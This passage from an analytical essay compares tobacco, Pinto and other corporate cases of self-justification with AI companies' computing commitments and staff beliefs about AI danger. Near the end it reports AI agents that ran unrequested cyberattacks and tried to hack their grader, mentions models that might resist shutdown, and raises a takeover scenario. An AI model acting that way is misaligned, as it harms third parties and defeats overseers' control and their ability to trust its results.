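Cigarette makers had more warning than 3M, because outside scientists published most of the evidence. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* begins with a 1939 paper in which two surgeons associated smoking with lung cancer, then cites a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that confirmed the association. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the help of John Hill, a public relations man. Hill persuaded them to create doubt by paying for science rather than shunning it.

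People in the industry were much less doubtful in private. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three British tobacco industry scientists visited American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. For decades afterwards, the companies publicly disputed both points.

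In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the cigarette companies in *United States v. Philip Morris*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her as finding that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, suppressed research and destroyed documents. She also found that the government had not shown that they purposely kept safer cigarettes off the market, and her willingness to reject such a serious charge makes her other findings more convincing.

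Even when companies lied, some of their employees may not have known the truth. In June 1955 the N.Z. Press Association's *Causes of Lung Cancer* reported that Elmer Hess, president-elect of the American Medical Association, did not think cigarettes had much to do with lung cancer. Hess had smoked all his life and could not see that it had done him much harm. Ernest Wynder, a cancer researcher on the same television programme, said the evidence strongly pointed to smoking as a major cause. A cigarette sales manager who wanted to believe Hess could have done so in good faith, although he would have had to ignore Wynder.

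The companies could also hire people who already had doubts. Clarence Little, the research committee's scientific director, was a geneticist who had worked for years on inherited cancer in mice, and he may well have doubted that smoking was an important cause of disease before the industry paid him. In his 1960 pamphlet *A Brief Review*, he emphasised disagreements among statisticians and joked that if smoking caused as many diseases as people claimed, it would be a dragon to make Saint George hesitate. An executive could take comfort from this eminent scientist's opinion without asking why the industry had chosen him.

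Some private doubts about nicotine's role in smoking lasted into the 1990s. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, describes a 1995 slide deck in which the company's scientists questioned whether nicotine alone explained why people smoked. They thought psychological and social factors were important too. A 1996 document adds that nicotine replacement did not adequately replace the nicotine from cigarettes, and that a growing number of people smoked only socially. These doubts seem to have been sincere, at least among some of the scientists. But the scientists could have thought that addiction had several causes and still known that cigarettes were addictive, which Philip Morris had publicly denied in 1994 on the grounds that smoking does not intoxicate.

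Executives' own smoking would be weak evidence of what they believed, because someone who smokes may be unable to stop. The companies lost their case but have continued to sell cigarettes.

### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto, a small car that Ford introduced in 1970, had a petrol tank behind the rear axle that could rupture if the car was hit from behind. Dennis Gioia, who became Ford's field recall coordinator in 1973, described his part in the case in *Pinto fires and personal ethics* (1992). He writes that Ford developed the Pinto in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43, and saved time by starting to make the production tooling before it had finished testing the car.

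Ford crash-tested 11 cars, and eight had potentially catastrophic fuel tank ruptures. The three that survived all had modifications to protect the tank. One possible modification would have cost $11 a car, but managers had set limits of $2,000 and 2,000 pounds for the Pinto and were reluctant to add anything. They also thought that small cars were inherently unsafe and that customers would not pay for safety.

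Of the four cases, the Pinto's tooling is where past spending most clearly affected a decision about danger. Moving the tank would have meant changing a design that the tooling had already fixed. But the cost of new tooling and the resulting delay were still to come, and a manager would have had to consider them even while ignoring everything Ford had already spent. The decision can therefore be explained without a sunk-cost effect. The tooling also does not explain well why Ford refused the $11 modification, which it could have made during production.

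Gioia repeats a well-known claim that Ford justified its decision on the Pinto with a memo comparing $137m for modifying 12.5 million vehicles with $49.5m for preventing deaths, burns and damage to cars. In the memo, Ford valued a life at $200,000, a figure it took from federal regulators. In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that the memo concerned fires in rollover accidents across American cars and light trucks, and that Ford had prepared it for regulators. The memo therefore shows how Ford argued against regulation, but it isn't good evidence of how the Pinto's designers made their decision a few years earlier.

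Gioia joined Ford in 1972 and had no part in designing the Pinto. He was a critic of big business who hoped to change it from the inside, and within about a year he was overseeing around 100 recalls. He looked for new problems by watching for many similar reports or faults with an obvious cause. The Pinto fires had no obvious cause and produced only a few reports. One included photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, but he filed it without marking it as special.

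Gioia briefly changed his mind after seeing a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected damaged vehicles. The sight revolted him, and he asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues did not share his reaction to the car and wondered why he had raised the issue. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

The recall office later learned about the crash tests and reconsidered. Its staff compared the Pinto with other small cars and concluded that it was the worst, but not by a dramatic margin. They decided it would be hard to justify recalling a car so similar to its competitors. Gioia again voted against a recall, although he says there was by then compelling evidence that people would probably die.

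Gioia owned a Pinto the whole time and later sold it to his sister. This is strong evidence that he didn't regard the car as a death trap, but it doesn't show that he thought nobody would die. Using a product oneself is better evidence about the risk to one user than about the total harm to all users. Suppose that two million Pintos were on the road and the fault killed 20 people a year. The risk would be about 1 in 100,000 per car each year, while traffic accidents of all kinds killed about 26 in every 100,000 Americans in 1972. Gioia could sensibly have accepted that risk for himself and his sister, but Ford would still have been selling a car whose fault killed 20 people a year.

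Gioia attributes his inaction to what psychologists call scripts, which are learned routines for recognising a situation and responding to it. Scripts let a busy person deal with hundreds of reports without thinking carefully about each one, but that person misses reports that do not fit the usual pattern. Gioia's script for a safety recall had him check whether a problem was frequent and had a traceable cause, but not whether selling the car was right. He had also learned to suppress his feelings about accidents to do the job.

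This explains Gioia's response to the early reports better than self-justification does. He was not responsible for the car, and he ignored the Pinto reports much as he ignored many others. A replacement with the same workload might have done the same. The last vote is harder for his theory to explain, because the staff had stopped to examine the car and knew about the tests. They had also already voted against a recall, so they had their own decision to defend. Comparing the Pinto with other poor designs gave them a reason to stand by that decision.

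Scripts also do not fully explain Gioia's views after he left Ford in 1975. He began teaching the case to business students and for several years remained convinced that he had been right, even when some of them were angry with him. He later decided that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. A routine for sorting reports should have stopped affecting his judgment once he no longer did that work. A simpler explanation is that he was defending his past conduct, although he may just have needed time to see the case differently.

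Gioia's account also reveals little about the engineers and executives who approved the Pinto's design, who had the most to justify. He worked in the recall office between 1973 and 1975, and most of the accusations that Ford resisted criticism after the fault was clear are about later years.

Ford modified the Pinto's fuel tank for the 1977 model year because of a new federal safety standard. In 1978 regulators formally declared the earlier cars defective, and Ford reluctantly recalled them. That August, three teenage girls died in Indiana after a van hit their Pinto. The state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, but the jury acquitted the company.

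### Hindsight, memoirs and missing cases

The harm these products did is clearer now than it was to some insiders at the time. Gioia had a thin file on the Pinto, which was one car among many, and in 1955 a cigarette manager could find a leading doctor who agreed with him. Calhoun and Hiller call injuries like those from asbestos "insidious" because they appear long after exposure, affect only some of the people exposed, resemble illnesses with other causes, and leave the victims scattered. Each of these features makes it easier for managers to be honestly mistaken about a hazard, or to pretend to be.

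Epstein asks in *Manville* why no asbestos company foresaw the wave of liability. If the companies had fully understood the danger and expected to pay for it, at least one would probably have left the business early. None did, which suggests that they misjudged something, but it may have been the law rather than the danger. Courts did not begin holding manufacturers liable to users on a large scale until the 1970s, so an executive in the 1940s could have known that asbestos scarred workers' lungs without expecting a court to ever make his company pay.

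Gioia's, Sells's and Johnson's accounts all come from people with reputations to protect. Gioia admits that his reflections may be "personal revisionist history" and that his analysis might look self-serving. Scripts are a more flattering explanation for his conduct than cowardice, and denial is a more flattering explanation for the conduct of Sells's former employer than fraud. Admissions that embarrass the speaker, such as Gioia's that he sold his Pinto to his sister, deserve more trust. Johnson also told Lerner things that do him little credit, but he joked that he would become forgetful if anyone called him to testify, so his account is more reliable where other evidence supports it. A 1991 report confirms that he had worked on measuring PFOS, and most of his account closely matched Hansen's.

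Documents written at the time avoid the problem of memory but have other biases. Lawyers for the victims found many of the most famous ones while looking for proof of deceit, and a relaxed memo from someone who sincerely saw no danger would have been less useful to them. A plaintiff's lawyer discovered Simpson's correspondence in 1977, for example, and Minnesota's attorney general released thousands of 3M's records after a lawsuit. Companies also influenced what their employees wrote. Ford's legal office forbade the public use of the word "problem" for a defect, even in service bulletins, and preferred "condition", so bland wording in such a document doesn't show what its author thought.

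The most serious difficulty is that these cases are famous because they ended badly. Suppose 100 companies each receive an early warning about a product, and 10 of the warnings are right. If half the managers dismiss the warning whether or not it is right, five dangerous products and 45 harmless ones stay on sale. Historians will study the five and probably never hear of the 45. They may conclude that the managers of the dangerous products were in denial, even though the managers of the harmless ones reasoned the same way and were right.

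Choosing cases like this can also exaggerate the importance of investment. A large company with valuable factories is worth suing and leaves many documents behind when it loses, while a small workshop that denied the same danger may have closed without leaving any. Even if both were equally likely to deceive themselves, most surviving evidence would be about companies that had invested heavily.

### What past investment explains

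None of the four cases clearly shows that sunk investment kept a product on sale, because future profit and the fear of lawsuits could also explain why the firms kept selling.

| Product | Money still to be made | Legal reason to stay quiet | What past investment might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Manville's sales kept growing after it added warnings | Workers could claim compensation, and later users could sue | Nothing clear, since the mine and plants were still earning |
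| PFOS | 3M increased production after the toxicity studies | Admitting contamination could invite lawsuits and regulation | Inventors' attachment to their work |
| Cigarettes | Companies still sell them | Admitting harm would have helped smokers to sue | Nothing clear |
| Pinto | It was one of Ford's few cars suited to the oil crisis | A recall could look like an admission of fault | Tooling that made a redesign more expensive |

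Fear of lawsuits is especially easy to confuse with a sunk-cost effect, because both depend on the past. Suppose a company expects to lose $100m by selling a product for another ten years, including compensation for new injuries. People it has already injured could claim $1bn if they discovered the cause, which the company thinks is 80 per cent likely if it withdraws the product and 30 per cent likely if it quietly carries on. Withdrawing would then cost it $800m on average, and continuing would cost $400m. So it keeps selling a product that loses money, although its managers know the danger and give no thought to what they have already spent.

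Calhoun and Hiller argue that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to withhold information from victims and fail to help them. Liability grows with the number of people a product has injured, whereas a sunk-cost effect should grow with the money spent. A researcher could separate the two by comparing a company that had an expensive factory and few customers with one that had a cheap factory and millions of customers. Manville, 3M, Ford and the cigarette makers had all invested heavily and exposed large numbers of people, so comparing them does not separate the two effects.

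However, profit cannot fully explain convenient beliefs. Kay points out that Britain's agriculture ministry, which was not a business, also mishandled the evidence about mad cow disease. He thinks a culture of blame makes people less honest about problems. If he is right, Manville's managers might have been slow to admit the danger even if asbestos had earned them nothing.

None of the usual explanations for a company's persistence accounts for Hansen's belief. She did not help decide to sell PFOS, and she feared a lawsuit less than her managers feared her data. She trusted the medical director, needed her job, and her family was proud of 3M. A company can apparently instill sincere belief in employees who have invested only their careers in the product.

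The best sign of attachment to past work comes from an annual picnic that Hansen's parents held for 3M scientists. In the summer of 1999, one of the creators of Scotchgard accused her of trying to tear down her colleagues' work, asked whether ruining other people's careers made her feel powerful, and walked away before she could answer. He was defending something he had made years earlier, as the self-justification account would predict, but Hansen does not recall him saying that the chemical was safe.

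## AI companies' spending commitments and how far they are sunk

Manville had paid for its mine, and Ford for the Pinto's tooling, before most of the evidence of danger emerged. By contrast, most of the money in headlines about AI companies' computing spending is money they have promised to pay later. Unlike sunk costs, these forward commitments may be cancelled, resold or renegotiated at a price, so they can influence a decision to stop for reasons unrelated to self-justification.

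Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to publish its obligations in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9bn, mostly for computing, in an amendment to its prospectus dated 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7bn of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6bn by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

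Several lower totals appeared in the press during the autumn. In September, before Anthropic had published anything, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) repeated an estimate by The Information. The first version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, left the total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts it described. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave one total for cloud services and a larger one that included chip leases, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a round figure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the total that Anthropic itself supplied a week later, which included deals signed after September. A later count in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) is lower because it leaves out data centre leases.

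| Date in 2026 | Total for Anthropic | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $517bn | Computing deals, press estimate | Parekh |
| 26 October | At least $475bn | Cloud services | Kahn |
| 26 October | Up to $750bn | Cloud services and leased chips | Kahn |
| 28 October | About $800bn | Computing commitments, rounded | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | All purchases and leases, including those signed after September | Rijo |
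| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same, updated | EconoTimes |
| 14 November | $671.5bn | Computing contracts at face value, without data centre leases | AIStockWire |

Anthropic's commitments could exceed even the largest total. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic left another $125bn to $150bn of Google computing, planned for 2028 to 2031, out of its table of obligations. But Anthropic may never have to pay some of what the total includes. About half of the total, $451.2bn, is payments on leases that had not started by the end of September, and some of those leases depend on the landlord getting financing or permits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the commitments that are conditional in this way, or that someone can terminate, at $213.8bn, of which Anthropic expected to incur only $4.3bn by September 2027.

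### What Anthropic has already spent

Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn. Anthropic had therefore used up about $10bn of investors' money, roughly 1 per cent of what it had promised to pay.

That comparison understates how much money is gone, because Anthropic had also spent its revenue. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24bn. Anthropic made operating losses of about $1.3bn over the same period, so its costs were about $34.5bn, including some non-cash charges. Any part of this that paid for computing time is sunk in the strict sense, because Anthropic cannot recover time it has used on rented chips. But even $34.5bn is less than 4 per cent of the commitments.

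The share sale then brought in far more than Anthropic had used up. Anthropic received about $91.6bn from the public offering and $26.0bn from a private sale to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). With the $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, the total is about $250bn, ignoring whatever it earned or spent in between.

If attachment to a project grows with the money already spent on it, Anthropic should be less attached now than it will be in 2030. But its founders have also given the company years of work and staked their reputations on it. These may matter more to them than the money, though contracts do not show how much.

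### What Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum even if it doesn't use their computers. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
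| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, or for blocks of capacity that it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

AIStockWire classes $441.7bn of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancellable, including those with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and another $218bn as partly cancellable.

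Anthropic's contract to rent computing from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, shows how little a headline total can reveal about a commitment. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described payments of $1.25bn a month and a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), by October the two companies had postponed the first date for giving notice and raised the price to about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic expected full delivery in December.

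If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. The six months from December to May would cost $18.6bn at the full rate, but Anthropic would pay less because one agreement would end early. So from December, Anthropic is firmly committed to less than a sixth of the $120.5bn.

Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic’s", so Anthropic doesn't seem to have negotiated this exit to keep itself free to stop. SpaceX can also use the clause to take the computers back, which might force Anthropic to slow down when it doesn't want to.

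### Why an obligation affects an unbiased manager

Suppose an AI company has contracted for $60bn of computing for the coming year. Selling its models would bring in $80bn and cost another $10bn in wages and other expenses, so the company would make a profit of $10bn by continuing. If its manager learns that the models are dangerous and considers withdrawing them, her decision should depend partly on the contract.

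| Terms of the contract | Cost of computing if she stops | Harm that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| She can cancel at once | $0 | More than $10bn |
| She can cancel on 90 days' notice | $15bn | More than $25bn |
| She can't cancel, but can resell at half price | $30bn | More than $40bn |
| She can't cancel or resell | $60bn | More than $70bn |

The manager in this example counts all the harm, estimates it correctly and ignores past spending. In the last case she owes the $60bn whether she stops or continues, so the payment itself isn't a reason to continue. But using the computing costs her nothing more, and stopping would lose $80bn of revenue to save only $10bn of expenses. She should have refused to sign the contract if she expected more than $10bn of harm, but once she has signed, she should continue unless that same estimate exceeds $70bn. Money already spent on last year's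 computing wouldn't change any of these figures.

The $60bn is a loss to the company but not to the world, since the supplier receives it and other customers could use the computers. If those customers would pay the full price, a manager who weighed everyone's interests equally would stop once the harm exceeded $10bn, whatever the contract. Signing a long contract therefore gives a firm a reason to tolerate harm it would have rejected before, even if nobody deceives themselves.

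In a passage of its prospectus that Kahn quotes, Anthropic similarly wrote that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments. After the first year's $70.7bn, it expects to incur about $381bn more by the end of 2030, or roughly $117bn a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn, or $68bn at an annual rate. Keeping its current customers would therefore not be enough, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

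Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue the computing will produce. He said it plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay even if demand is weaker than expected. If its forecasts are sound, growth should exceed that case about nine times in ten, which leaves some room for a cautious decision that reduces revenue. However, the forecasts presumably don't include a decision by Anthropic to stop selling its best models.

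Other companies would share the cost if Anthropic stopped paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google and Broadcom, which both profit from sales of Google's chips, have agreed to absorb part of the losses so that lenders will offer cheaper loans. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy these chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35bn of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29bn of it. These arrangements reduce what creditors could lose if Anthropic failed, but they give its suppliers more reason to want it to survive. Google, Microsoft and Broadcom also bought shares in November's private sale, although those shares carry almost no votes.

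### OpenAI and Oracle

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has similar commitments but publishes less about them. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation in which the company planned to spend about $856bn on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. In February it had given investors a target of about $600bn, though the two figures may not cover the same things. It expected to spend $278bn more cash than it brought in over the five years.

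A plan is easier to change than a contract. AIStockWire counts $730.4bn of contracts that OpenAI has signed, but no public document gives the cancellation terms for $688bn of that, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI could leave on 90 days' notice or has to pay whatever happens. These terms make a large difference, as the example of the $60bn contract suggests.

OpenAI has probably spent more of its investors' money than Anthropic has. It spent $34bn in 2025 and took in $13bn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The $21bn gap in that year alone is about twice what Anthropic had used up by October 2026. But OpenAI put little of the money into buildings or equipment of its own. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported that it had no debt and was investing only $46m a quarter in such assets.

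Suppliers own the assets instead. Oracle, a software and cloud company, has a contract worth about $300bn to provide OpenAI with computing. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle, after raising $20bn in November, announced that it had all the money it needed to perform the contract, partly through financing from its own vendors. Once Oracle has spent this money on data centres, it can't recover the construction costs by backing out. It can only rent out the computers or sell them for what they are then worth.

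### What data centres are worth if training slows

A company worried about dangerous AI might stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones. The effect on the value of data centres would depend on how much of their capacity the company had used for training and research, and on who else wanted that capacity.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4bn on serving customers and $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for research. The quarterly accounts suggest that the $9.7bn may already include the $2.4bn, but even then about three quarters of Anthropic's computing costs would have been for research.

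Existing models earn far more than they cost to run, and research uses most of the computing. Anthropic's obligations give it a strong reason to keep selling its existing models but a weaker immediate reason to keep training new ones. Over several years, selling and training are harder to separate, because the company needs rapid growth and customers may leave for a competitor with a better model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

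If one company slowed its training, others would probably take the spare capacity. SpaceX told American regulators that the computers it rents to Anthropic "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. It had a motive to say so, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the contracts. But other evidence supports the claim. SpaceX wrote that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the sites it was renting to Anthropic (highlighted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also spent $5.0bn in the third quarter on short-term computing that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, which suggests that spare capacity was scarce. While capacity remains scarce, a company might lose little by giving up a long-term contract, if the supplier let it transfer the contract to another company.

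A slowdown across the whole industry would cost a data centre's owner more than a slowdown by one customer, because training causes much of the scarcity of computing capacity. Suppose a data centre cost $40bn to build and three quarters of its value came from training. If one customer stopped training and others took over that capacity at 90 per cent of the old rent, the data centre would be worth $37bn. If every customer stopped training and the rent for that capacity fell to a third, it would be worth $20bn, or less if the glut also drove down the rent for serving existing models.

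A company with many data centres is in much the same position as Bénabou's investor with ten unfinished houses. If its managers accept that the most advanced models are too dangerous to train, they must also accept that everything they have built is worth less.

Data centres are still easier to reuse than most of the assets in the earlier cases. Shoreham had little use beyond generating nuclear power, whereas a data centre's chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one.

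### Which conditions of the experiments are present

Anthropic's leaders clearly meet one condition of the escalation experiments, responsibility for the original decision. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of its seven co-founders, who together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. In Guenzel's data, by contrast, a new chief executive had usually taken over by the time a company sold a business. But a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects most of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These directors could act as outsiders with no earlier decision to defend, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

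AI companies have also committed themselves in public. On the website for its share sale, Anthropic quotes its founders' belief that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that when Oracle announced its financing, it said any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Executives who have made such public statements may find it embarrassing to back down.

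Anthropic's public position also gives it a respectable way to stop. It warned investors that its models might resist being shut down or create existential risks, and as a public benefit corporation it must weigh its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. If it withdrew a model, it could say it was keeping its word, whereas a cigarette company that withdrew its product would have contradicted decades of advertising.

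The bad financial news so far has been ambiguous. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss. It attributed the loss mainly to the expensive short-term computing and to a $2.0bn charge for matching donations. Shares in Oracle and other suppliers fell on 8 October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50bn a year, when investors had expected $70bn. However, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, explains that investors had raised the earlier figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. Participants in Hantula and Bragger's experiment spent more after ambiguous feedback, but they later received clearly bad results. None of the AI companies discussed here has yet had clear evidence that its investment is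 failing, and without such evidence, spending more is not escalation in the usual sense. Evidence that a product is dangerous is a separate matter, because a company can have plenty of it and still be profitable.

The companies are only partly free to stop. Other shareholders can't easily outvote Anthropic's founders, and the company has enough money to pay the coming year's commitments several times over. But it would still have to pay for much of its computing if it stopped, whereas most participants in the experiments could abandon a project without owing anything more. If Anthropic keeps selling a model after a serious warning, its contracts may be enough to explain the decision. The SpaceX agreements will provide a slightly better test of escalation from the spring of 2027, because Anthropic will be able to leave them with three months' notice. If it stays after such a warning, contractual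 obligations won't explain the decision, although the revenue from using those computers still might.

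## AI companies' beliefs about danger and decisions to pause

An AI company may keep selling a model after a warning because a contract requires it, but that would not explain why its staff thought the model was safe. If past commitment leads people to deceive themselves, AI developers can be expected to rate the danger lower than outsiders who have seen the same evidence.

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a forecast of how certain biases might lead developers to release an AI system that nobody could stop and that did not share human aims. One was escalation of commitment. A team whose powerful system was hard to align, meaning hard to make do what people intend, might keep working on the same design instead of changing to a safer one. Critch left the passage out of a paper after a prospective coauthor objected, and released it several years later. He had picked biases that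 he thought replicated well, but later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have made escalation a less reliable basis for a forecast.

Critch also expected optimism bias, which leads people to think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to their peers. Developers might accept that AI was dangerous in general but still overrate the safety of their own systems compared with everyone else's.

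### Insiders who think AI could kill everyone

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after moving there from OpenAI. In his announcement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

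Hubinger plainly acknowledges the danger, but he could still be underestimating it, since someone who would otherwise have put the chance at 30 per cent might have persuaded himself that it was 10. But nobody has a reliable figure to compare with his. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, many serious researchers put the chance far lower, and some put it at practically zero.

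Coxon's resignation is not explained very well by critics' claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, which might also benefit from hype, but he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so he may have more to gain, though announcing that his employer has no plan seems unlikely to promote it.

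Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers sound more moderate in the press than in private. Cigarette makers, too, held more alarming views in private than they expressed in public, but they publicly denied the danger. If Coxon is right, AI executives admit the danger but understate how much it frightens them.

Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Under the self-justification account, senior staff should be less concerned, because they made the decisions and have the most to defend. However, senior staff may know more about unreleased models, and Anthropic's earliest employees may have joined because they were already worried. Marks was also giving his impression of his colleagues, not survey results.

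Some staff appear to feel the discomfort that Festinger described. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to current employees at their invitation. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he describes a continuous process of "conflicted feelings", with people asking whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". Kokotajlo thinks they are doing something wrong, so he may notice doubts more readily than contentment. But people protecting a comfortable belief would be unlikely to invite him to speak.

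### Justifying the work instead of denying the danger

In Festinger's theory, people can also reduce dissonance by keeping a troubling belief and adding another that justifies what they are doing. For AI developers, an obvious candidate is the belief that a less responsible company would take their place if they stopped.

Festinger and Carlsmith's ratio of conflicting thoughts shows how AI researchers could become more comfortable with work they consider dangerous. Suppose an AI researcher's thought that her work might help to kill everyone has a weight of 9, and her salary and interest in the work have a weight of 3. The ratio is 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75. If she also comes to believe that her employer is keeping worse companies from taking the lead, and this belief has a weight of 15, the ratio falls to 9/(9 + 3 + 15), or about 0.33, and she feels much more comfortable even though she is as afraid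 of AI as before.

This justification works only if AI is dangerous, because otherwise it would matter much less who built it. Staff who rely on this justification therefore have no need to play down the danger and may have a reason to emphasise it. Ford's recall staff used a milder version of the justification when they decided that the Pinto was not much worse than other small cars.

According to The Next Web, Coxon thinks researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff are biased in what they believe about their rivals, and a researcher who asked them only about the chance of catastrophe would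 miss this.

This version of the theory can explain too much. If low estimates of the danger count as denial and high estimates count as part of a justification, no estimate could count against it. A better test would be whether people's opinions of rival companies get worse after they join an AI company, without any new evidence about those rivals.

### Amodei's case for continuing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers AI dangerous but argues for building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks building AI too fast would be reckless, so he wants Anthropic to build it carefully, succeed commercially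 and get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how one company could make the others safer. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. A careful company can publish its methods for others to use and can influence its rivals through hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

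Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence and also speeds up the whole field. He has changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has started to speed up its own development. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

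Even so, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This promise gives little protection against self-deception, because the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose. A rule tied to a test result would be firmer, particularly if outsiders wrote the rule and ran the test.

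Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. This shows something about Amodei's priorities, but not that his argument is a rationalisation. If a careful company has to stay near the front to influence the others, it needs a great deal of money, and its chief executive could sensibly sell shares to raise it, just as one who only wanted to win would.

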